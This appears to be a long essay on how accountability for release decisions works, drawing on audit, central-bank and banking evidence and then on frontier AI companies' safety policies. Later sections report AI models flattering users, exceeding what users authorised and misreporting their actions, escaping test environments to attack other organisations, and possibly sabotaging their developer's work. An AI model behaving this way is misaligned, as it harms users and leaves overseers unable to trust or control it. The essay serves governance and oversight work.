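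A likely explanation is that someone judged on results can save her reputation only if the failing project recovers, so she has a reason to keep backing it. Castellan would be in this position if Tarn-4 began to cause trouble in December. Withdrawing it would mean admitting failure, whereas the model might still recover if she left it on sale. If the board instead judged her on whether she reviewed the flagged accounts and acted on them, withdrawing the model could count in her favour.

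In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates also found that people who had to explain their process made better use of the available information, while accountability for outcomes made judgments less consistent. Both studies were short and used artificial tasks. Over several years, people judged only on process might keep following an outdated procedure, and people judged on results might notice sooner that it no longer worked. The case for judging the process is strongest for rare dangers, because a release team may wait years to learn whether it judged one correctly. It gets faster feedback on some other questions, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests.

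### The claim that signing first makes people honest

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments and data on more than 13,000 car insurance policies. Customers who signed first appeared to report driving about 10% more miles, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums. Governments and companies were interested because moving a signature costs almost nothing.

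In 2020 the original team and two other researchers published six new experiments, including a direct 1,235-person repetition of one of the original laboratory studies, and found no benefit from signing first. The following year, researchers at the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none above that, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances and a few drive much further. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

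Tarnside therefore has no good reason to expect that putting Castellan's signature at the top of the form will make the record more honest. Even with genuine data, the insurance study could not have shown whether signing makes people more honest at all, because every customer signed somewhere on the form.

### Auditors who sign and auditors who are only named

Better evidence on signatures comes from auditing. An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts, but in many countries the public used to see only the name of the partner's firm. Britain began requiring partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

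Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared audits from the year before the signature requirement with audits from the year after it. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect measures, including *abnormal accruals*. For example, if a company counts £10 million of sales as income before its customers pay, while similar companies count only £4 million, it may be inflating its profits and its auditor may be letting it.

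Carcello and Li found that after the change, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Auditors also expressed formal reservations about more companies' accounts, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees rose significantly. The results were generally similar when Carcello and Li compared British companies with companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

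This is the most favourable evidence for a signature, but it covers only one year on each side of the change, and those years fell around the financial crisis. British auditors had other reasons to become stricter, and the comparison with foreign companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected auditors in each country similarly. The requirement also made the signatures public, so the study can't separate the effect of signing from the effect of publicity.

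The Netherlands introduced a similar requirement before Britain did. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with British audits. They detected no substantial change on any of several measures. Their statistical tests suggested that an economically significant effect was unlikely, so the result is probably not just due to too little data.

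In 2009, the US audit regulator suggested having partners sign audit reports personally, arguing that "the act of signing itself" would make them feel more accountable. Audit firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations and that signing would expose them to more lawsuits. After six years of argument, the regulator instead required firms to name the partner in a form published on its website. Firms must file the form within 35 days of when the audit report first appears in a company's official filings. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017, and American partners still sign in the name of the firm.

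Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) examined the first months under this rule in *What's in a Name?*. When they compared each company's audit with the previous year's, several measures of quality had improved. They then checked whether quality had also changed at two groups of companies that the rule should have affected less. One group had already named their audit partners at shareholder meetings and published the recordings or transcripts online. The other had received their audit reports shortly before the rule began.

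Compared with these groups, companies newly covered by the rule became quicker to report bad news in their earnings, but the other eight of the nine measures of quality showed no statistically significant effect. The researchers calculated that any effect on those eight was no larger than a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies normally vary, so a modest improvement was still possible. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had named their partners early, but not relative to the other group.

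*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) studied the same rule and reported better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in its first year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it compared audits before and after the rule without a comparison group. If American audits were improving in 2017 for some other reason, the improvement would look like an effect of the rule. The design Cunningham and colleagues used handles this problem better, but it also covers only the first year.

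The Dutch result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signatures work and published names do not, because Dutch partners had to sign. Publishing American partners' names may instead have added little because they already had so much to fear from lawsuits and inspections. A signature may have made more difference in Britain, which does not allow the kind of class action that American auditors face. For Tarnside, this would mean that naming Castellan matters most if nobody could previously have identified or punished her.

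### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

Auditors and their firms also influence what goes into a company's accounts, so it is hard to observe how a partner's own judgment changes. Researchers can observe judgment much more directly on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, because they can read what its members said.

The Federal Open Market Committee has seven governors, who are based in Washington, and twelve presidents of regional banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they believed their words were private with what they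 said when they knew the public would read them.

Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would make members reluctant to test half-formed ideas. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) looked for this effect in 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members became less likely to say they disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate, but their formal votes did not change. Meade and Stasavage regard this as a useful check because the committee had always published its votes, so the new policy gave members no new reason to change them.

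Formal votes hide much of the committee's disagreement. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) collected 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Members' spoken recommendations differed from the committee's decision 22% of the time, but only 7% of formal votes were dissents. The researchers also measured disagreement with the chair, counting any recommendation at least a quarter of a percentage point from the chair's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time under secrecy. After allowing for economic conditions, the researchers estimate that the governors' rate fell by about ten percentage points after 1993 and the regional presidents' rate fell by less than half as much.

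Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, doubt that publication did any lasting harm. They argue that disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only slightly, and that new members with moderate views joined the committee during the period. They searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for language associated with reasoning. It appeared in 14.3% of sentences before the change and 18.6% afterwards, but most of the increase began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After accounting for the chairman and other influences, they found that publication had no significant effect. But a person can use the language of reasoning while agreeing with the chairman, so this result does not rule out a loss of dissent.

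*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) found that meetings became more scripted after the news broke. It followed the 19 members serving at the time, from four years before the news to four years after. In the discussion of interest rates, the average member made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers.

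Other events might explain some of this. The economy changed, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members are still building their reputations, so publication should affect them more.

In the opening discussion of the economy, newer members began to use more numbers and raise a wider range of topics than their experienced colleagues, which suggests they were preparing more thoroughly. In the debate on interest rates they became more cautious. The number of questions a newcomer asked fell by more than it did for someone with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, and the difference was 52% of the earlier average. Newcomers' language also suggested less dissent. But when the researchers applied the same comparison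 to Meade and Stasavage's coding of spoken dissent, they found no significant difference between newer and more experienced members.

Newer members nevertheless gained influence. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, became more likely to take up topics the newer members had raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. This measure can't establish whether the committee set better interest rates, because members may take up a colleague's topic even when the colleague is wrong.

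Iaryczower and colleagues tried to answer that question with a mathematical model of how members vote. They estimated how well informed each member was, whether they leaned towards higher or lower rates, and how much they cared about looking competent. They estimated that publication made correct recommendations more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. The overall improvement came mainly from members suppressing their personal leanings to appear competent and unbiased, which outweighed the harm from conformity.

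That conclusion depends on the model, because nobody can look up the correct interest rate for a meeting in 1985. It also depends on treating mistakes in booms and recessions as equally bad. Someone who worries more about inflation than unemployment might use the same estimates to argue for secrecy.

All of this evidence is about recording debate, since members' votes were already recorded by name. A company that records its release meetings could expect people to arrive with better figures and challenge each other less. It might get more of the benefit and less of the harm by collecting written assessments before the meeting and not recording the discussion, as long as the final record includes any remaining objections. The Federal Reserve's experience doesn't show whether this would work, and people might also start settling matters privately before the meeting.

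### Bankers who could lose their wives' money

The strongest evidence that personal consequences change risk-taking comes from New England banks about 150 years ago. In the 1860s, bank managers there usually owned shares in their banks, and shareholders could owe more than they had invested if a bank failed. Under traditional marriage law, a husband controlled much of his wife's property, so his creditors could take it. States then passed laws protecting a wife's property from her husband's debts, but couples who had already married did not get the same protection.

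Suppose two bankers each own $20,000 and have a wife with $30,000. If his bank failed, the one who married before the law could lose $50,000, while the one who married after it could lose only $20,000. The public knows both men's names equally well, and in the incentive model they differ only in how much they could lose.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks between 1867 and 1880 according to whether their managers had married before or after a law that reduced the liability of those who married later. Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873. The differences were largest where the law had reduced a manager's liability the most.

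Wedding dates were not random. Bankers who married later were probably younger, and young managers may take more risks whatever the law. But age alone would not easily explain why the effect was greatest among the men who gained the most protection. The study is therefore quite convincing about liability, but the threat was severe, since a banker who could lose most of his household's wealth had far more reason to be careful than a modern executive who expects, at worst, a fine like Abarca's.

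### Chief executives who certify their accounts

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

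That summer, before the law passed, the securities regulator ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in 2007 that share prices and trading hardly responded to these statements, which suggests investors learned little from them. A 2006 study by Beverly Hirtle found small share price gains at 42 banking companies, possibly because outsiders find banks harder to understand. Both studies measured what investors believed, but an executive might become more careful without investors noticing.

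In a 2008 paper, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys studied company accounts from 1987 to 2005. Companies increasingly used accounting choices to adjust their reported profits until 2002. They did so much less afterwards, but began to use real business decisions more for the same purpose. A company might, for example, cut useful research in December or offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward. Its chief executive could then certify the accounts truthfully, even though the company was worse off.

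If certification caused this change, it redirected the behaviour without stopping it. The evidence can't show whether it was the cause, because the same law created a new audit regulator and required stricter checks on internal controls, and the scandals had frightened executives and auditors. A similar shift could happen at Tarnside. If Castellan had to certify that the model had passed its hacking tests, engineers might train it to refuse the particular requests in those tests but not similar ones.

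In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Act. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Several of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, and some testified that Scrushy had known about the fraud, which he denied. He had signed the reports, but prosecutors also had to prove what he knew when he signed. An executive who understands this has some reason to sign without asking questions, unless the record includes the warnings that staff sent her.

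### What British banks told their regulator

Britain's senior managers regime combines recorded responsibility with personal liability, so it is closer to the arrangement at Tarnside than most of these examples are. The Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed firms for an evaluation published in December 2020, and about 95% said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. The Financial Conduct Authority interviewed bank staff for a review the year before and found that senior managers took their accountability seriously, but that many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

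The 95% figure is weak evidence about risk. The firms were answering their regulator, which can fine their managers, so they had reason to be positive. Even an honest manager cannot know how she would have behaved without the regime. A bank could also count longer minutes and more detailed handover notes as better behaviour while making the same loans.

Bank failures, bad loans and customer complaints would be more informative, but the regime began for all British banks in March 2016, leaving no similar British banks to compare them with. Within three years the country had voted to leave the European Union and large banks had separated their high-street business from their investment banking, which could also have affected these outcomes. Insurers joined the regime in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Researchers could compare firms already in the regime with firms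 not yet in it, but insurers take different risks from banks, and the pandemic began three months after the last group joined. No published study appears to have isolated the regime's effect on bank risk.

### Testing approvals of AI

No study yet appears to compare AI releases with and without a named approver. Such a comparison would be hard because frontier companies release few major models, keep most of their approval records private, and often change their testing and approval rules at the same time. If a company names an approver in the same month that it doubles its safety staff, either change could explain a later fall in incidents.

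A company could learn more from its routine updates. Tarnside might assign 200 of them at random, sending half to a named manager who must give written reasons and half to the existing committee. It could plant a known fault in some of the files, such as a missing test result, and count how many each group caught before release. It would also have to record how many sound updates each group delayed, because a manager who refused everything would catch every fault. Serious accidents would be too rare to compare, because with a 0.1% chance of harm from each update, the expected number across all 200 would be 0.2.

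### What varied and what moved

| Evidence | What varied | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner and Tetlock, a review of experiments | Expecting to explain a judgment | More careful thinking under certain conditions; otherwise conformity or self-defence |
| Simonson and Staw | Accountability for process or for results | Those judged on process put less new money into a failing product |
| Signing-first experiments | Position of a signature | Nothing in the 2020 experiments; the journal retracted the 2012 paper |
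| Carcello and Li, Britain | Signature and published name | Several measures of audit quality improved; fees rose |
| Blay and colleagues, Netherlands | Signature and published name | No substantial change |
| Cunningham and colleagues, United States | Published name without a personal signature | No significant change on eight of nine quality measures |
| Burke and colleagues, United States | The same rule, without a separate comparison group | Quality and fees rose; delays fell |
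| Meade and Stasavage, Federal Reserve | Published record of debate | Less spoken dissent; no change in votes |
| Gardner and Woolley, Federal Reserve | Published record of debate | No significant change in the language of reasoning |
| Hansen and colleagues, Federal Reserve | Published record of debate | More figures and fewer questions; newer members conformed more but gained influence |
| Iaryczower and colleagues, Federal Reserve | Published record of debate | Less disagreement with the chair; better recommendations overall, according to their model |
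| Koudijs and colleagues, New England banks | Personal liability | Managers with less to lose took more risk, and their banks lost more in the depression |
| Cohen, Dey and Lys, Sarbanes-Oxley | Certification and criminal liability, along with other reforms | Less manipulation through accounting choices, more through business decisions |
| Prudential Regulation Authority survey | Recorded responsibilities and personal liability | About 95% of firms reported better behaviour; the survey did not measure risk |

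## How frontier AI companies approve releases

Tarnside is invented, but several real developers have published the procedures they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, traces the practice to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counts sixteen companies that promised such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four that joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by August 2025.

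These policies deal with severe dangers, such as a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon. A company may use a completely different process to approve a change to its chatbot's tone. The policies are also only promises to follow a procedure. An outsider would need the approval record to check whether a company kept its promise for a particular model, and companies rarely publish those records.

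### From test results to a decision at Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude models. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 until February 2026, the chief executive and one other staff member decided whether a model could be released.

Staff first compared the new model with the last fully tested one. They had to test the new model fully if its *effective compute* was at least four times as great, or if six months of improvements to existing models had built up. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. Suppose one model has three times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, and its successor has three times as much again. Each increase is less than fourfold, but the successor has nine times the effective compute of the tested model, so it needs a full test. The rule therefore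 catches gradual change, as Kestrel's fixed 90% limit does for PleuraFlag.

In a full test, staff worked out how somebody might misuse the model and checked whether it had the necessary skills. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get around its safeguards, so they tested versions without safety training. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. Staff then wrote a *Capability Report*, in which they set out the evidence, argued that the model was well below each danger threshold, and made recommendations about release.

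If Anthropic could not argue convincingly that the model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and add stronger safeguards. This rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's head of engineering felt he had to prove that the rockets were unsafe.

The report went to the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer*, whose main job is to make sure the company designs and follows the policy properly. They judged whether the evidence was good enough and decided any questions about release. The policy assigns these duties to roles, but outsiders could identify both people. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that its co-founder Jared Kaplan was taking over as Responsible Scaling Officer. If a model needed stronger safeguards, the same two people decided whether those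 were adequate and had to approve them again at least once a year.

Before going ahead, the two executives had to send their decision, the report and their colleagues' feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. If Osei had worked at Anthropic and put her objection in that feedback, the directors would have received it before the release. But Anthropic didn't require the executives to get approval from the board or the Trust. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust.

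The Responsible Scaling Officer approved releases, interpreted unclear passages in the policy and received staff reports of violations, and these jobs can conflict. Suppose the officer decided that safeguards could withstand "persistent attempts" at misuse because they had held up for a day. An employee who thought a day was too short would normally report the problem to the same officer. The policy let staff take complaints about the officer's own conduct to a director, but to do so the employee would have to treat a disagreement about wording as misconduct by an executive.

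The policy also had no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. If the chief executive could overrule the officer, requiring the officer's approval would add little.

Changes to the rules can matter as much as decisions made under them. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state from the attackers its stronger security standard had to withstand. It began applying the stronger safeguards to a model the same month. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as minor and lists it in a public history of the policy. Outsiders can therefore see that the standard changed just as the company had to meet it, but not who proposed the change or whether anyone objected.

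The same history includes a review of the policy's first year, in which Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the added risk minimal. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could have confirmed that both executives received the Capability Report without assessing whether they were right to accept it.

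### Risk Reports and the Trust's new powers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that test results often did not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

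An approver then has to decide without the evidence the procedure was supposed to supply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If the model could have, Anthropic would have had to make a further argument about safety. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgment than it would like, so it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

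Version 3.0 made such reporting regular by requiring Anthropic to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's models, the ways they might cause harm, the safeguards in place and the overall level of risk. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages, but in certain circumstances outside experts without major conflicts of interest must see an almost complete version and publicly review the report. According to Anthropic, its models did not yet require outside review in February, but it was already running trials of the process.

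A Risk Report gives outsiders more to question than a list of test scores does. But it covers several models over months, rather than a single decision on the day it was made, as an approval record does. If Anthropic released a model in March and published a report in May, the report could explain why the risk seemed acceptable in May, when the company already knew how the first two months had gone. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, refined how Anthropic publishes updates about individual models between the regular reports.

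The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained some powers in version 3.2, from 29 April. It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. The power over reviewers is valuable because a company choosing its own could pick lenient ones, but it is much weaker than the power to stop a release. If a review were alarming, the Trust would have to persuade the executives or the board, or use its influence over who sits on the board.

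The rewrite also loosened some commitments. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as binding. This is more candid than retaining promises it expects to break, though an executive who misses a goal only has to explain the failure. One goal is to build central records of all the company's critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These records could help an investigator reconstruct a release if they include the executives' reasons as well as the engineers' actions.

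### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, describes how the company approves releases. Staff test a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, which advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

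The Safety Advisory Group is therefore in much the same position as Osei. It has expertise and a formal place in the process, but leadership may reject its advice. The board's power to reverse a decision is stronger than any power version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust. But directors have to hear about a decision before the release to reverse it in time, and the disputes over OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft suggest that they sometimes found out late.

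OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level. The dangers it covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

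OpenAI must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, taking the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations into account. It must also record the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding, which resembles the expiry field in Castellan's record. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's hacking ability because people can use the model only through a monitored service. That justification would fail if someone stole a copy of the model. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to update a model's report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, and to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

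The framework makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees the risk for EU purposes. The framework does not name an accountable executive, so a regulator would know which company to contact but would have to ask who had accepted the risk. Britain's senior managers regime requires a bank to state in writing who that person is before anything goes wrong.

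### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that go much further, though they apply to training, not release. They cover *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. A model can become dangerous during this process, for instance by escaping the isolated computer system where it attempts the tasks.

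OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train a frontier model. It would like these documents to eventually be safety cases, meaning structured, evidence-based arguments that the training is safe enough. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models develop unexpected abilities.

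According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in the Chinese financial press, the argument must cover how the team trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it during training. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically. An approval that lapses when a condition goes unmet works on the same principle, but JPMorgan's reviewers had no such approval.

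The guidelines then set out how people should challenge and approve the argument:

| Step | Who acts | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The team running the training | Reasons for believing that the run is safe |
| Dissent report | Another member of staff | A search for holes in the argument and a separate assessment of the risk |
| Written reply | The training team | An answer to each problem that somebody can check later |
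| Senior review | Research leader, head of safety and chief scientist | A veto for each of them |
| Performance review | The senior leader in charge of the run | A personal reason to take the safety case and any incident seriously |
| Oversight | Internal bodies such as the board's safety committee, and auditors | Access to the safety case and enough information to check it |

The dissent report makes it less risky to object. Osei had to volunteer her criticism of Tarn-4 and might have seemed obstructive, while someone assigned to find problems looks competent when they find one. The assignment could still become routine. A writer who knows that the training will go ahead might list three harmless weaknesses and leave out a serious one, so it matters who chooses the writer and who decides their next promotion.

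Individual vetoes are an old proposal. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, argues that a risky release should need the agreement of four separate groups. It claims that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, which is plausible because NASA replaced one Thiokol manager's refusal with another's signature. The commentary adds that the rule works if a company intends to follow it but is easy to ignore otherwise.

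Three vetoes might stop many more dangerous training runs than one, but they would also stop more safe ones. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops a dangerous run is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The chance that at least one stops a safe run is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

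The gain shrinks if each reviewer relies on the others. If all three read only half the files, and catch nothing in the files they skip, each recognises 30% of dangerous runs and together they catch about 66%, hardly better than one careful person. The gain disappears if the safety case leaves out the danger and nobody has other information. The dissent report therefore matters to the vetoes too, because it gives reviewers a second account of the risk.

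卜 also reports that the training, testing and internal use of AI agents must leave records that nobody can alter. After a serious incident, OpenAI should publish its findings, and employees should be able to request the original records through an established channel. A board could use these records to check whether the safety case was accurate.

OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and is still putting them into practice. They also leave a gap at release. A model might pass every training review and then go on sale under the Preparedness Framework, which has the Safety Advisory Group advise and leadership decide. OpenAI could close the gap by requiring a dissent report and individual vetoes for releases too. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards.

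### How the companies compare

The table below compares these procedures with those of four other developers. Its last four rows describe policies the companies published in 2025: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies often revise such documents.

| Company | Who decides | Person or role | Recorded dissent | What the company publishes |
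|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Roles | Internal feedback goes to the board and the Trust | Policy, its history and summaries of reports; Risk Reports since version 3 |
| OpenAI, releases | Chief executive or a delegate, after advice | Role | No separate dissent report | Frameworks and system cards |
| OpenAI, training runs | Three senior reviewers, each with a veto | Roles | Dissent report and written reply | Guidelines; findings after serious incidents |
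| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies, such as safety councils | Bodies | None described | Framework, model cards and some safety reports |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Roles | Staff can report concerns anonymously; no dissent report | Framework and information on models' abilities and risks |
| Meta | A leadership team | Group | None described | Framework and model documentation |
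| xAI | No release approver identified; an owner for each main risk | Roles | Staff can take urgent concerns to government; no dissent report | Framework and model cards |

None of these policies names the person who must sign. Using a role instead is sensible in a document that should outlast the current staff, and it works well if only one person holds the role at a time. An investigator can immediately identify the chief executive, but approval by "a leadership team" creates the problem of many hands, because each member may remember supporting a decision that somebody else made. A company could keep the role in its policy and put the person's name in each approval record.

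In December 2025, Lily Stelling and three colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve could have scored 52%. On decision-making, SaferAI looks for an owner for each major risk, a management committee that meets regularly to discuss risk, a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, and a way to escalate incidents.

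The study graded published documents, so a low score does not prove that a company makes bad decisions. A company might hold careful release meetings but describe them vaguely, or describe careful meetings that it doesn't hold. However, a board or regulator can't hold executives to a procedure that the company has not written down.

Two of the companies have since changed their documents in ways relevant to these criteria. Anthropic added outside review and gave the Trust a say in choosing the reviewers, but made some of its safety goals non-binding. OpenAI's guidelines make a senior leader accountable for each training run and specify who can stop it, which comes close to naming an owner for the risk and setting a procedure for going ahead. Both companies would probably score higher on challenge now, although OpenAI's improvement depends on guidelines it has not finished introducing.

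### Two decisions that OpenAI explained

Companies occasionally explain a decision after the public has noticed it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

On 2 May OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh the favourable results against the testers' impressions. It released the update on the strength of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

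The user trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because it measured something different. If users like being flattered, a flattering model will score better with them, and a bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident of the wrong conclusion. If the approval record had included a field for objections, somebody would have had to write down why the trial answered the testers' doubts, and the weakness of that answer might have become obvious.

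OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It explained in useful detail why it had overruled testers, but it attributed the decision to "we", so readers cannot tell who made it or whether that person had spoken to the testers.

The second decision was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed this on 28 September 2026, the same day as the training guidelines. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

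An agent that does more than it was asked is worse if it also fails to report what it did. If an agent asked to tidy a folder also deletes a backup, the user may be able to recover the files if told, but otherwise may discover the loss months later. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after a release. Internal safety matters because cancelling a public release does not by itself stop employees from using a model.

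This is good evidence that OpenAI can refuse a release close to its launch date, at a commercial cost. A decision log with no refusals would be a reason for suspicion, and OpenAI's now has at least one. The refusal is weaker evidence that the company has fixed the problem of April 2025, when GPT-4o passed the measured tests but still worried testers, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed such tests. Stronger evidence would be a release that OpenAI stopped because experienced staff distrusted a model despite its excellent scores.

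Jain's explanation also doesn't establish who made the decision, since the person who announces a refusal may not have had the power to make it. If Jain could have stopped the launch alone, then as OpenAI's head of safety she has much more authority than the Preparedness Framework gives her. If she needed the chief executive's agreement, the next refusal will depend on his agreement too.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. A company under more financial pressure might have released a similar model, and the public would have had no say in either case. Better approval records would not resolve this objection, because it is about who has the authority to decide. They could make it easier for an outside body to review the decision, if a government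 gave it that job.

### Are objectors safe?

A dissent report depends on someone being willing to write it. Events at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 raised doubts about whether people would be willing, even as the company made dissent a formal part of its training process.

Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to warn that security was inadequate, months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. Executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

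The two employees had put their objection in writing and sent it to people with the power to act, which is most of what an objector has to do for an approval record, but doing so did not oblige the executives to resolve the objection before going ahead. Under the September guidelines, the training team would have to answer a dissent report in writing, and any of three senior reviewers could stop the run. The guidelines would have helped the two employees only if their warning had reached whoever wrote the dissent report or one of the reviewers.

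At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped to lead the company's work on safety cases. According to *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心, OpenAI said it dismissed them because an internal investigation had concluded that they broke its rules on sensitive information, allegedly by sharing confidential material with outside safety evaluators without following the set procedures.

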